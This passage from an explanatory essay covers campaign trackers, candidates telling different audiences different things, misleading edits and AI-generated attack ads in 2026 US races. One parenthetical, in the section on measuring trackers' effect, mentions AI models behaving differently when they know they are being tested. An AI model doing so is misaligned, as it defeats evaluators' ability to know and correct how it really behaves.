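Dan Osborn, who ran for the Senate in Nebraska in 2026 as an independent with Democratic backing, also explained himself on tape. His 2024 campaign advertisements had praised Donald Trump's border wall. At a private meeting he held with Hispanic and Black Democrats in July 2026, one of them asked about that praise, and Osborn called the wall "a joke" and "a symbol of racism". The questioner suggested that he had changed his language to win votes. Osborn answered that campaigning and serving in office were "two separate pots", and that campaigning was "about trying to win votes in a Republican state".

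Politico obtained the audio and reported it in September, according to Raw Story's *Leaked audio catches Senate hopeful's eye-watering admission on Trump’s border wall* (2026). Osborn then gave Politico a statement crediting Trump with securing the border and promising to fight for a wall "where it makes sense".

Osborn defended walls in public in September, about two months after mocking one in private. That makes an honest change of mind between 2024 and 2026 harder to believe than the dates of the advertisements alone would suggest. Someone could still think both that Trump's wall is a racist symbol and that some stretches of border need a barrier, but a voter who heard only one of these versions would have a poor idea of the other.

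Journalists published two more findings about Osborn's record on immigration. The Washington Free Beacon's *Nebraska ‘Independent’ Dan Osborn Compared Immigration Enforcement to Nazi Germany* described audio from a town hall in October 2025. CNN's research team found a video in which he recalled that his union had turned to federal immigration authorities during a strike in 2021, according to Mediaite's *Democratic-Backed Senate Candidate Reportedly Called ICE on Migrant Workers*. In 2026 he was criticising the same authorities. A rival's researchers may have supplied the leaked recordings, since sources often ask reporters not to name them, but the public evidence doesn't show that a tracker was responsible for any of the three findings.

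Trackers also missed the two best-known private remarks of recent presidential campaigns. A bartender recorded Mitt Romney's comments about the "47 percent" at a fundraiser, and a citizen journalist who supported Barack Obama recorded him saying that bitter voters "cling to guns or religion". Trackers have the most trouble getting into private events, where candidates have the most reason to speak differently.

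### How much do candidates really change their message?

People who run tracking operations are convinced that candidates tailor what they say to their audience, which is why Michael Brodkorb wanted video from both Minneapolis and Mankato. William Davis, research director for Minnesota's Democrats in 2018, told MinnPost that a candidate's message to a reporter might be "very different from what they're telling their people in Wabasha", a small river town. Gina Countryman, a Republican organiser, said politicians were more forthcoming in front of people they felt comfortable with. At the national groups, Tim Miller and Rodell Mollineau warned that a politician could no longer say one thing at the senior centre and another at the chamber of commerce.

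All five had worked in this business or were selling it, and none backed up the point with a pair of clips. Brodkorb, who had watched more speeches than most, spoke only of slight differences. Trackers who film candidates tend to describe repetition. Flynn could recite Klobuchar's lines before she spoke them, and he and the Democrat tracking her opponent agreed that the candidates rarely strayed from their talking points. A former tracker who followed Republican presidential candidates around New Hampshire told International Business Times that the job mostly produced "policy stuff".

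An experiment on the US Senate suggests how politicians can tailor a message without contradicting themselves. In *Explaining Explanations*, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) arranged for each of the 100 senators to receive two letters from constituents, one supporting immigration reform and one opposing it. Every senator got the same two texts, so differences in wording between offices could not explain why a senator's two replies differed. A major immigration bill died in the Senate in 2007 when supporters lost a vote on cloture, the procedure for ending debate, so each senator had a recorded position to explain.

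Senators were as likely to answer letters from constituents who disagreed with their vote as from those who agreed with it, and equally likely to tell both groups how they had voted. This is some evidence that they weren't simply telling people what they wanted to hear.

Senators tailored their letters mostly through what they added. A senator who had voted to advance the bill would tell an opponent of immigration about that vote, then mention amendments to spend more on border security. A senator who had voted against advancing it would tell a supporter of reform about efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers. The researchers call this compensating. Senators also reinforced their position by adding details that pleased constituents who already agreed with it. Some sent nearly the same letter to both sides, but a majority did not, according to Chipman's *Neil Malhotra* (2015),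 an article from Stanford's business school. It quotes the researchers' conclusion that senators showed different faces to different audiences "without being openly dishonest".

The researchers then randomly assigned members of the public to read a real reply, either tailored or plain. Readers of tailored letters were more likely to support the senator but much worse at remembering how the senator had voted, even though the letter told them. Nearly everyone who read a plain letter got the vote right, and tailoring cut that accuracy almost in half, a result Malhotra compared to a coin flip. At that rate, readers as a group had lost track of where the senator stood, but most had not been persuaded of the opposite.

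Suppose Hale wrote letters like these. She would tell the ranchers that she was voting for the water bill, then spend four paragraphs on compensation for ranchers. The conservationists would get the same sentence about her vote, followed by four paragraphs on fish. A researcher could compare the two letters and find no false statement and no incompatible promise. Yet many ranchers might conclude that she opposed the bill.

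A researcher could still expose this from a tracking archive by comparing whole speeches, measuring how long Hale spent on each subject and noting what she left out. A ten-second clip wouldn't be enough. An even better test would be to ask people leaving each event how they thought she would vote. Neither method produces a good advertisement, so a tracker's employer has little reason to pay for it.

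The study is a limited guide to campaign speeches. The senators' votes were already public, so lying about them in a signed letter would have been foolish, and staff probably drafted most of the replies. A challenger who has never voted on a bill has more room to make incompatible promises, especially aloud and in private. The experiment also covered only one issue. It is good evidence that sitting senators usually tailored their replies on that issue by changing the emphasis, but weaker evidence about candidates like Cobb and Osborn, whose private remarks went well beyond that.

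Senators can even prepare the two messages in advance. Malhotra pointed out that a senator may vote for a bill and also vote against ending the filibuster that is blocking it. The senator can then truthfully tell the bill's supporters about the first vote and its opponents about the second. Researchers reviewing old votes would easily find both, but they might disagree about whether to call them a contradiction.

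### Hours of footage for each clip

WUSF reported during the 2012 campaign that trackers record hundreds of hours, "maybe thousands", for each gaffe that goes viral. This was a reporter's impression rather than a count, but it is plausible. American Bridge had 17 trackers on important congressional races at the time. If each filmed five hours a week for 40 weeks, they would have recorded 3,400 hours. If three clips from that footage became nationally known, that would be about 1,100 hours per clip. The hours and the number of clips are guesses, but halving or doubling either would still give hundreds or low thousands of hours per clip.

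Individual success stories make tracking look more productive. Kevin O'Brien's popular clip of Conrad Burns, for example, came from only about 50 hours of tape. But newspapers rarely profile trackers who spend a year on the road and catch nothing.

The yield also depends on what counts as a use. Nobody watches most of the footage again, but some of it helps a researcher confirm a candidate's position or appears later in an advertisement, as Romney's "free deal" remark did. Counting those uses raises the yield above one clip per thousand hours, though no tracking group appears to have published figures showing by how much.

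It is even harder to say how much of what trackers catch is candidates giving different messages to different audiences. Very few of the famous cases are of this kind, but they probably understate the share. A gaffe makes sense in ten seconds to people who know nothing about the race, while a contradiction over a water bill may matter only to voters in one state, and a local advertisement could use it without any national reporter noticing. Still, tracking groups have good reason to publicise a clear case, and both parties have been filming on a large scale for more than a decade. The shortage of well-known examples is therefore some evidence that flat contradictions are rare in the places trackers can reach.

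American Bridge could use its own archive to get a much better estimate of how often candidates give different audiences different messages. Its researchers could choose candidates and issues at random, pull every recording in which a candidate discussed the issue within the same month, and have people who don't know the candidate's party compare what each audience heard. They would need to count omissions as well as incompatible promises, and to publish the results for consistent candidates too.

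## How do candidates behave when a rival is recording them?

Suppose Hale learns that a tracker will film both her dinner with ranchers and her speech to the conservation group. She could take the same position on the water bill with both audiences, tell both that she is still studying it, or ask the ranchers to ban cameras and then speak freely. Any of these would prevent the damaging clip, but only the first would help voters learn how she plans to vote. So a fall in recorded contradictions wouldn't prove that candidates had become more honest.

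Real candidates have tried all three, and some have also jammed the recording or befriended the tracker. Most of the evidence about why they do it comes from politicians and campaign staff.

### Training for the camera

By 2016 the parties' House and Senate campaign committees routinely trained candidates to deal with trackers, according to National Review. Candidates learned to pretend to be on the phone so they could ignore shouted questions, while staff kept a clear path to the exit. If staff worried about how a candidate would react, they sometimes sent a friendly tracker to give him practice. A spokeswoman for the National Republican Congressional Committee called the advice on physical contact "daycare rules", meaning candidates should keep their hands to themselves.

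William Davis, the research director for Minnesota's Democrats, wrote a memo telling candidates to be courteous to trackers and wave hello. He told MinnPost that trackers wanted candidates to shout at them, and that a candidate might see the same tracker for the next 14 months.

In 2010 Bob Etheridge, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, grabbed a man with a camera by the wrist and neck and demanded to know who he was. The video became an attack advertisement, and Etheridge lost his seat by about 1,500 votes. Political Wire (2012) said the incident had probably decided the race, which is plausible given the small margin.

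Some candidates are more than polite to trackers. In October 2021 Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey, told a town hall that it had "a very special guest", Chris, the tracker working for his opponent, Phil Murphy. Ciattarelli explained Chris's job, asked the audience not to give him a hard time and said that he himself had nothing to hide. Fox (2021), in *The newest member of the Ciattarelli entourage*, suggested that Ciattarelli may also have been warning his supporters to watch what they said.

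Candidates and their trackers can become friendly. Senator Chuck Grassley used to take his tracker out for hamburgers. Ryan Flynn, the Republican who tracked Amy Klobuchar in 2006, supported her re-election in 2012, according to Stassen-Berger of the Star Tribune. But a candidate gives up almost nothing by welcoming a tracker, so doing so is poor evidence that he says the same things elsewhere.

### The case that recording makes candidates more honest

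"You don't get to have multiple, different messages anymore," the Republican organiser Gina Countryman told MinnPost in 2018. Her argument is about deterrence. Suppose Hale's promise to the ranchers would win her 300 votes, and she would then lose 5,000 if it were exposed. If the chance of exposure were above 6%, she would be better off not making the promise. A tracker doesn't have to attend every event to deter her, as long as she can't tell which ones the tracker will miss.

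Trackers have filmed thousands of hours and caught few flat contradictions. Deterrence might also explain this, but so might candidates never having made many incompatible promises, or now making them where nobody is filming. Tedra Cobb and Dan Osborn both spoke freely in private long after tracking had become routine, so deterrence doesn't work everywhere.

Defenders of tracking add that honest candidates have little to fear. Sara DuBois, a former tracker for a left-leaning group, told NPR that cameras wouldn't change much for candidates who were "candid and consistent" and had policies people supported. Robert Andrews, then a Democratic congressman, said in Roll Call's *Recess Lesson* (2010) that unguarded moments did damage when they revealed hypocrisy, but not when they only showed that a politician was human. His colleague Steve Cohen, who had been widely mocked for a video of himself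 dancing in a sweat-soaked shirt, said it did him no political harm.

### The case that it drives out candour and humour

Dan Lungren, a Republican congressman from California, was consistent but still suffered for something he said. At a town hall in 2008, a constituent asked what Lungren had done for him. Lungren recalled replying that he hadn't come to Washington to do anything for the man, but to help him do something for himself. He said his opponents used only the first half of that reply. He told Roll Call that he then began checking his speeches for anything people might misconstrue.

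Even a candidate who gives every audience the same message has reason to be careful, because a rival can clip any sentence that sounds bad on its own. Jokes are especially risky. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican state senator running for the US Senate in Washington state, told NPR that he was sometimes tempted to say something ironic but knew opponents would take it out of context. Brian Crowley, a political consultant, used to put his notebook away when he was a reporter so that candidates would relax. He thought that candidates who now seemed stiff were often just afraid.

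Voters lose useful information if candidates stop thinking aloud or admitting the drawbacks of their own policies. Before the August 2025 recess, the NRCC sent House Republicans a memo with ready-made language for talking to constituents, according to OPB's *As Republicans face voters during tense town halls* (2025). A candidate who repeats such a script everywhere will never contradict herself, but her constituents will mostly learn what the committee wants them to hear. Parties would probably write these scripts even without trackers, but trackers make it riskier to depart from them.

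Some candidates still benefit from speaking candidly. James Talarico, a Texas state representative, became famous through viral videos and won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in March 2026. Republicans were soon searching years of his remarks on race, gender, religion and immigration for material to use against him, according to Cooper (2026), an Associated Press report.

I find the case for a chilling effect better supported by direct testimony.

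 Lungren described changing his own speeches, whereas neither Countryman nor DuBois named a candidate who had dropped a double message because of a camera.

### What visibility does to votes

The evidence on votes is better than the evidence on speeches. In *Consistency versus Responsiveness*, Cayton (2017) studied when members of the US House reverse their positions. He tracked unemployment and foreclosures in their districts from 2007 to 2010, along with repeated votes on unemployment benefits, the bank rescue known as TARP and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. He then compared votes on final passage, which are highly visible, with the procedural votes that few voters follow but that decide whether a bill reaches final passage.

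Most members stayed consistent, but they switched more often on final passage than on procedural votes. Those who switched on unemployment benefits and TARP tended to be responding to local conditions. Members whose districts had large rises in unemployment were much more likely to support extending benefits, even if they had opposed it before. Local conditions had no such effect on procedural votes, which almost entirely followed party lines.

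In Cayton's study, members changed their positions more often where voters could see them, which fits poorly with the idea that being watched makes politicians consistent. The results suggest that visibility makes politicians more responsive to voters, which may be good but isn't the same as consistency. But parties put more pressure on members over procedural votes, so visibility may not explain the whole difference. The study also did not involve trackers.

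Candidates change their published positions too, even though anyone can save a copy of a web page. Goddard (2026), in *Some Candidates Are Scrubbing Their Websites*, quotes a Washington Post report that candidates often remove contentious positions after winning a primary. In 2026 Republicans were quietly deleting mentions of Donald Trump. They presumably thought the old text would hurt them more than a rival pointing out the change.

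### Keeping the camera out

NPR reported that by 2012 many organisations expected trackers and were declaring their meetings private or "closed press", which could also deprive candidates of news coverage. Some campaigns had already become more secretive. In 2010 Tom Corbett, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, did not publish his campaign events, according to WHYY's *Political candidates remain cautious of recording devices on campaign trail*.

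The Yavapai County Democrats turned away two trackers in 2022 and told Arizona Agenda that they banned outside cameras because they taped their own events. Many candidates also tape their own events so that they can answer an unfairly edited clip with the full version, but they can withhold the recording when the full version is worse than the clip.

Filming at private venues can lead to confrontations. In May 2017 an American Bridge tracker was filming Scott Wagner, a Republican state senator running for governor of Pennsylvania, at the Country Club of York. Wagner told the audience, "You're about to see your senator in action," then strode over to the tracker to loud applause and took the camera. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An angry Sen Wagner takes matters into his own hands literally* describes a second video, which the tracker shot on his phone, in which Wagner tries to block the lens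 and the tracker, who came away with a bloody finger, complains of an assault.

Wagner told the Associated Press (2017) that the American Bridge tracker whose camera he took had no business filming at a private club. American Bridge said it got the camera back without its memory card. Prosecutors brought no charges. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2017) said that "both men acted inappropriately" and that Wagner, as a public official, should have controlled his anger. Wagner had a reasonable case for asking the tracker to leave, but taking the camera gave American Bridge a far more dramatic video than a country club speech probably would have.

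Bernie Moreno, the Republican candidate in Ohio's 2024 Senate race, regularly invited audiences to record him. At a town hall in September he repeated the invitation, and someone secretly recorded him saying that it was "a little crazy" for suburban women to vote on abortion alone. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, spent weeks attacking him over it. In October Moreno's staff began holding a device near Democratic trackers to drown out their audio with a strange noise. The campaign told Business Insider that it used the device only against trackers (*Ohio GOP candidate in key Senate race uses anti-recording tech*, 2024).

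Five days later, Mother Jones reported that the device had also ruined an ordinary voter's recording of an event in Ottawa County. The magazine verified that she didn't work for a campaign. The Ohio Democratic Party, which had an obvious interest in publicising the article, reproduced much of it in *Bernie Moreno Caught in Another Lie* (2024). But the claim is technically plausible. The seller of one such jammer advertises a range of up to 33 feet across a 270-degree angle, which would cover everyone sitting near a tracker.

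Democrats also obstruct recording. Staff for Senator Mark Begich of Alaska threw an America Rising tracker out of a public town hall, according to the Washington Free Beacon (*Begich Constituent Kicked Out of Public Event by Lower-48 Campaign Operative*). Fox News reported that an aide to Stefany Shaheen, a Democratic congressional candidate in New Hampshire, repeatedly pushed a pastry into an America Rising tracker's camera in 2026.

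### Complaints about trackers

Candidates sometimes have good reason to want trackers gone. In 2012 about 50 House members from both parties signed a letter objecting to trackers who filmed candidates' homes and family shopping trips, according to IVN. Reid Ribble, a Republican who helped write the letter, had found a video of his house on YouTube.

Four years later, an America Rising tracker questioned John Gregg, the Democratic candidate for governor of Indiana, as he walked his 84-year-old mother through a parking lot. Mike Gehrke, who had sent out many trackers as a Democratic research director, called for new ground rules. In *When Does Tracking Go Too Far?*, America Rising told Campaigns & Elections that the incident was a one-off at a public event and that no rules were necessary.

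Voluntary limits on tracking have not lasted. Roll Call's *GOP Campaign Tracker Violates Bipartisan Truce (Again)* (2017) described an America Rising tracker pursuing Senator Heidi Heitkamp in Washington despite an understanding between the parties. By 2024 the Republicans' own Senate committee was often posting videos of Democrats in the Capitol's hallways.

Complaining about trackers can also backfire. In 2010, Mark Dayton, who was running for governor of Minnesota, said trackers crowded him so closely that he couldn't greet people. Republicans called his reaction "bizarre" and printed T-shirts for their trackers.

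### Fewer open events in 2025 and 2026

Republicans in Congress have sharply cut back their town halls, though trackers are probably not the main reason. The table shows counts of in-person town halls made in 2024 and 2026 by LegiStorm, a company that collects data on Congress. The earlier figures come from Lester's *GOP town halls outnumber Democratic town halls* (2024), and the later ones from a Kansas City Star column quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas Senator Marshall Seyz Town Halls Too Dangerous* (2026).

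| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2024 | 236 | 127 |
| January to June 2026 | 39 | About 300 |

The total number of town halls hardly changed, but Republicans held about five-sixths fewer and Democrats held more than twice as many. Republican leaders had begun discouraging town halls in 2025, after angry confrontations over federal layoffs and spending cuts. That August, the chair of the Ohio Republican Party urged candidates to avoid the City Club of Cleveland after a crowd there repeatedly interrupted Moreno, according to WYSO's *Ohio GOP chair calls for Republicans to avoid appearances at City Club* (2025).

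On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at an event at a Utah university. Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, said she would no longer do outdoor events, Deseret News (2025) reported. Two prominent Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, cancelled appearances, but This Is Tucson found that cancellations were rare. In September 2026, the campaign of Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, said that an armed attacker had lunged at her at a fair and that several people were hurt (Viviani, 2026, *Armed assailant lunges at Democratic gubernatorial candidate during Ohio fair, campaign says*).

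Violence threatens both parties, so it can't by itself explain why one party held more town halls and the other held fewer. Anger at Republican policies fits the pattern better. Whatever the cause, trackers lose some of their best opportunities when politicians stop taking unscripted questions from the public. The Office of Congressman Joe Neguse (2026) announced a bill in September that would require every member of Congress to hold a public town hall each month.

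### How to measure the effect of trackers

No published study appears to isolate the effect of trackers on what candidates say. Comparing tracked and untracked candidates would be misleading, because parties send trackers to the closest races, where candidates are likely to be more careful anyway.

Researchers could instead work with a party that wanted to track 200 state legislative candidates but could afford only 100 trackers. They would sort the candidates into similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair got a tracker for the whole campaign. They would also need to know what the other 100 candidates said without visibly filming them, because filming might cause the caution they were trying to measure. (People who test AI models face a similar problem when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.) The researchers could survey people as they left events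 and ask what the candidate had promised on several issues.

If trackers make candidates more honest, different audiences of tracked candidates should report fewer conflicting promises but just as many specific ones. Fewer specific promises would suggest that the candidates had become vaguer. The researchers should also count open and closed events and survey people at both, in case candidates had only moved their conflicting promises to closed events. The experiment would probably still understate the total effect of recording, because candidates without a tracker know that anyone in the audience may record them on a phone.

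## How accurate is material gathered and released by a rival?

Dan Lungren said his opponents used his real words but left out the half of his reply that explained them. A misleading edit like this cuts a genuine recording or quotation so that it gives the wrong impression. Rivals also make false claims and practise selective disclosure, which means publishing true findings that help their case and withholding the rest.

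### False claims, misleading edits and selective disclosure

David Perdue, a Republican who won a Senate seat in Georgia in 2014 and lost it in a runoff in January 2021, was both a source and a target of inaccurate attacks. During the runoff, his campaign ran an advertisement about a "China scandal" involving his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff. The advertisement alleged an investigation that FactCheck.org's *FactChecking the Georgia Senate Runoffs* described as nonexistent. In 2014, a Democratic super PAC, Georgians Together, attacked Perdue over equal pay for women. PolitiFact (2014) rated its claim Mostly False because Perdue said he supported equal pay and the group could point only to his opposition to a single bill.

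Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look doubtful, so these verdicts don't show how often rivals' claims are false or which party makes more false claims. Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of attacks.

In November 2011, Mitt Romney's campaign released a misleadingly edited advertisement in which Barack Obama said, "If we keep talking about the economy, we're going to lose." Obama had said those words in 2008, but he was quoting the campaign of his opponent, John McCain. Romney's team had cut the part that made this clear. Reporters quickly pointed out the edit because they could find the full speech.

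American Bridge's campaign against Perdue in the Georgia runoff is a harder case, because the group relied on real votes. In its advertisement, Dave, a former Marine drill instructor and lifelong Republican, accused Perdue of "voting for pay raises for himself while he votes against military pay raises". The advertisement ran more than 1,200 times in its first days. FactCheck.org's *Cherry-Picked Pay-Raise Attacks on Perdue* (2020) examined the three votes behind the claim.

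Members of Congress get an automatic cost-of-living raise unless they pass legislation to stop it, which they have done every year since 2009, usually with a few lines in a much larger bill. Perdue voted against two of these bills, in December 2016 and March 2018, and American Bridge counted both as votes to raise his own pay. The March 2018 bill also funded a 2.4% raise for the armed forces, so the group also counted that vote as one against military pay. The third vote, in September 2018, was against a bill that included a 2.6% military raise.

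Perdue had explained each vote in a statement at the time. He objected to the $1.3 trillion cost of the March 2018 bill and to Congress's habit of funding the government for a few months at a time. He did not cite congressional or military pay as a reason. The advertisement also left out his support for other bills that included a congressional pay freeze and his votes for a 3.1% military raise in 2020.

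Zach Hudson, a spokesman for American Bridge, told FactCheck.org that "nothing in that statement is untrue" and that it didn't matter what else Perdue had voted on. Hudson had a better argument about military pay, since Perdue did vote against bills that contained raises for the troops. But every vote the group cited was against a huge bill that happened to block a congressional raise, not for a raise. A viewer could have confirmed that all three votes took place and still come away with a false idea of Perdue's views.

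### Geer's defence of attack advertising

Attacks like these may still give voters better evidence than candidates' praise for themselves. John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, made this case in *In Defense of Negativity* (2006), arguing that all advertisements exaggerate and that voters need opponents to discuss a candidate's weaknesses because the candidate won't do so fairly. Attacks also need more support than self-praise. Few people will ask a candidate to prove that she wants better schools, but people will want evidence if she says her opponent plans to close schools.

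Geer studied advertisements from presidential campaigns between 1960 and 2004, and counted any criticism of one candidate by another as negative. According to Vanderbilt University (2006), he found that attacks were more likely than positive appeals to concern issues and to include evidence. He told WNYC Studios that attacks were also more specific and more often about things that mattered to the public. His examples include a 1964 advertisement that, according to the University of Chicago Press, gave seven pieces of evidence that Barry Goldwater wanted to change Social Security, the public pension system.

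Attacks grew from about 20% of the content of presidential advertisements in the 1970s to more than 60% in 2008. But *Fanning the Flames* (Geer, 2010) reported that personal attacks had stayed level for 40 years and that policy disagreements had driven most of the growth. Geer also told an audience in Minnesota that opposition researchers usually verify their claims before releasing them. The Minnesota Daily reported that Joanne Miller, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, said positive advertisements don't get such thorough checks.

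The main weakness in Geer's argument is that an advertisement can cite evidence and still mislead. American Bridge's attack on Perdue cited specific votes on specific dates, so it would count as well documented. A reviewer of *In Defense of Negativity* in the journal *Perspectives on Politics* accepted that criticism is the opposition's job, but asked whether attack advertisements do it well or distort voters' choices. Geer's data can't fully settle that question because they measure how often attacks come with evidence, not how often the evidence supports the conclusion.

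His results also may not apply to smaller races. Presidential candidates attack each other in front of the largest press corps in the country, while a super PAC in a House race may face one local reporter or none.

Geer could fairly say in 2006 that attackers had to find evidence, but AI has since given critics another argument, because attackers can also fabricate what looks like evidence. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively in attack advertisements, often to show opponents doing or saying embarrassing things.

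### Why a rival has reason to be careful

A group that edits a clip dishonestly risks exposure if someone releases a full recording, which the candidate may have made. Recordings can also be used to correct errors in journalism. In January 2021 the Washington Post, relying on an anonymous source, reported that Donald Trump had urged a Georgia elections investigator to "find the fraud". Two months later Georgia's secretary of state released audio of the call, and the paper admitted that it had misquoted him, according to TheBlaze, a conservative outlet. For establishing exact words, a tracker's footage has an advantage over a source's memory.

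The target can also reply, and usually knows the record better than anyone. For example, Perdue's staff told FactCheck.org about his votes for the 2020 military pay raise, which American Bridge had no reason to mention.

A false charge may also hurt the accuser later. A research group depends on reporters taking its calls, and a reporter who gets one bad story from it will be less likely to trust later ones. This gives the group a selfish reason to check its material internally, as Hale's researchers did.

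These pressures work best against false claims, which one document can often refute. Exposing a misleading edit requires the full recording. Selective disclosure is the hardest to expose because someone must discover what the group left out. Hudson's reply suggests that American Bridge cared about being able to defend each statement, which is a much lower standard than giving voters a fair picture.

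### The press as adjudicator

After the 1988 presidential campaign, David Broder, the Washington Post's leading political reporter, urged his colleagues to check political advertisements as closely as they checked speeches. By 1992, the major newspaper in every state had some form of "ad watch".

Geer argued that news coverage of political advertising gave campaigns a new reason to attack, because journalists ignore an advertisement that praises a candidate but write about one that starts a fight. Since 2000, about 80% of network evening news stories on political advertising had been about attacks. In 2004 a group called Swift Boat Veterans for Truth attacked John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, in advertisements that only about a million people saw on television. The New York Times and the Washington Post published 344 stories about them, and by September 80% of Americans had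 heard of them.

Of the 19 journalists and consultants Geer interviewed, 17 agreed with him on this. He admitted the idea was hard to test, and people in the business may overestimate how much coverage matters. But the Swift Boat figures show that reporters can spread a charge far beyond its original audience, even when they mean to examine it.

Parties also use fact-checks against their opponents. The Democratic Party of Georgia published a list of the times news organisations had found Perdue's claims false. Each verdict may have been fair, but the party chose which to list, so the list was selective disclosure.

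### When nobody checks in time

Small outlets with few staff are easier to fool. In June 2025, days before the Oklahoma Democratic Party's convention, an audio clip appeared in which John Waldron, a state representative seeking a party post, seemed to disparage Black leaders in Tulsa. The Black Wall Street Times (2025) published a story about the clip, but later had it analysed, concluded that it was an AI fake and retracted the story in full.

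Rivals can also release material without going through reporters. In November 2025 someone posted a 25-second clip on Reddit in which a speaker identified as Jeremy Moss, a Jewish state senator running for Congress in Michigan, said the whole purpose of his campaign was to keep America supporting Israel. Few people noticed the clip until Aisha Farooqi, his opponent in the Democratic primary, posted it on X on 21 July 2026. Moss won the primary two weeks later. An advocacy group, the American Independence Project, then posted the clip and got more than 1.5 million views, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* (2026).

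The advocacy group had added captions that made the speaker seem to say that Israel used the United States as a "pawn", which nobody says in the clip. Moss called the recording manipulated and said it contained things he had never said, but did not make clear whether he was denying all of it. Goodwin (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* that Moss's Republican opponent thought Moss might have been denying only the captions. The false captions may therefore have made it easier for Moss to avoid a question about the rest of the clip.

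Farooqi had said that "a simple audio analysis" would confirm the voice was his. The Post asked specialists to analyze the recording. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, found no sign of AI or splicing, and the file's metadata suggested that someone had recorded it on an iPhone. But he could not authenticate it, and nobody could establish who made the recording or what the speaker said before and after. Primary voters had cast their ballots weeks before this analysis appeared.

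A correction published after election day comes too late to change anyone's vote. A permanent group such as American Bridge has a reason to protect its credibility, since it will need the same reporters in two years, but a group formed for a single race can close the next morning. Legal penalties are rare. The political consultant behind a 2024 robocall that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice was fined $6 million, but a group that merely leaves out half of a voting record faces no such penalty.

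### AI-made video in the 2026 campaign

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026) in Nieman Lab. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, counted the ads as the campaign went on. The table combines figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) with figures from Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

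| Count in 2026 | Advertisements found | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About 20 |
| Early September | 164 | Just under 80 |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than 137 |

More than 70% of the videos in the October count did not disclose their use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, and ads without them are harder to spot. But the totals also include harmless uses, such as an artificial handshake in place of stock footage, so the $187 million was not all spent on fake speeches.

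The law did little to stop the fake speeches. No federal rule required a disclaimer for AI. More than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political ads by June 2026, most commonly requiring a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. But a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) cited research suggesting that labels don't stop false ads from persuading voters.

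Some of the fakes were entirely invented. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, promoted an AI-generated video in which his Democratic opponent called voters "peasants". Others altered real remarks. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican, Ken Paxton, released a realistic advertisement in which an artificial James Talarico talked about God and gender. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) found that Paxton's team had combined Talarico's real remarks, changed some of the wording and removed some of the context.

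Paxton probably weakened his own case by doing this. He had genuine, controversial quotations that Talarico could have been asked to defend. Instead, Talarico could truthfully say that the video was misleading. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own.

AI has made a clip of unknown origin less useful as evidence, because anyone can now fake one. Footage from a known person who can supply the uncut file and say where they were standing may be more useful than before, since a fake can't easily match those details. This helps professional trackers but does little for leaked audio like the recordings of Dan Osborn and Mike Rogers, because the public doesn't know the sources.

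### Dismissing real recordings as fake

A politician may dispute a recording even after his own staff have confirmed it. On 16 August 2026, two days before Florida's Republican primary, a doorbell camera filmed a man in campaign clothing looking through a voter's mail. Congressman Randy Fine's office confirmed to the celebrity news site TMZ that the man was Fine. After Fine won the primary with 58% of the vote, a TMZ reporter asked him about the video. He said he wasn't sure it was real and suggested that AI might have made it, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* (2026). He also said his office had only told TMZ that the man looked like him.

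There is strong evidence that Fine is the man filmed looking through a mailbox. Payne (2026), in *What We Know About Ring Video Showing Man Looking Through Mailbox*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, found that Fine wore the same shirt and cap as the man in a campaign video posted two days after the footage. A police report also named Fine, though the authorities had not confirmed the man's identity. But Dan Bilzerian, the primary rival who spread the footage, went too far when he announced that Fine had committed a felony, because the video doesn't show the man taking anything.

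Trump did much the same in September 2025, when a video showed someone throwing bags out of a White House window. His staff told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but hours later Trump said it was "probably AI-generated". Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, also quoted him as saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

Researchers call the benefit that politicians get from such denials the "liar's dividend". But some denials are true. When a supposedly leaked recording seemed to capture Vice President JD Vance criticising Elon Musk, a computer scientist ran it through 20 detection programs for PolitiFact, and all of them classified it as likely fake. Moss's denial remains unresolved, so it would be unfair to say he dismissed a genuine recording.

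If Hale calls the clip of her speech to the ranchers a fake, the tracking group can make her denial less believable. The tracker can say publicly that she filmed it, and ranchers who attended the dinner can say what they heard. The group could also publish a digital fingerprint of the uncut file that same night. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the recording, so it would show that the file hadn't changed since then, though not that it was genuine to begin with. A guest who secretly records a private dinner and wants to stay anonymous can't offer most of this proof.

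## Do voters punish contradictions that a rival exposes?

Proving that a clip is genuine helps keep candidates honest only if somebody acts on the clip. Political scientists have run many experiments on how voters react when a politician changes position, but far fewer on how they react when a politician tells different audiences different things.

### What criticism adds

In *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, Gooch (2022) gave each of 2,694 Americans one of six descriptions of an imaginary House candidate. In every version, the candidate had campaigned to raise the yearly cap on asylum seekers from 15,000 to 50,000. One group read nothing more. The others also learned what the candidate did after winning, and some of them read that critics accused the candidate of flip-flopping. Everyone then rated the candidate from 0 to 100.

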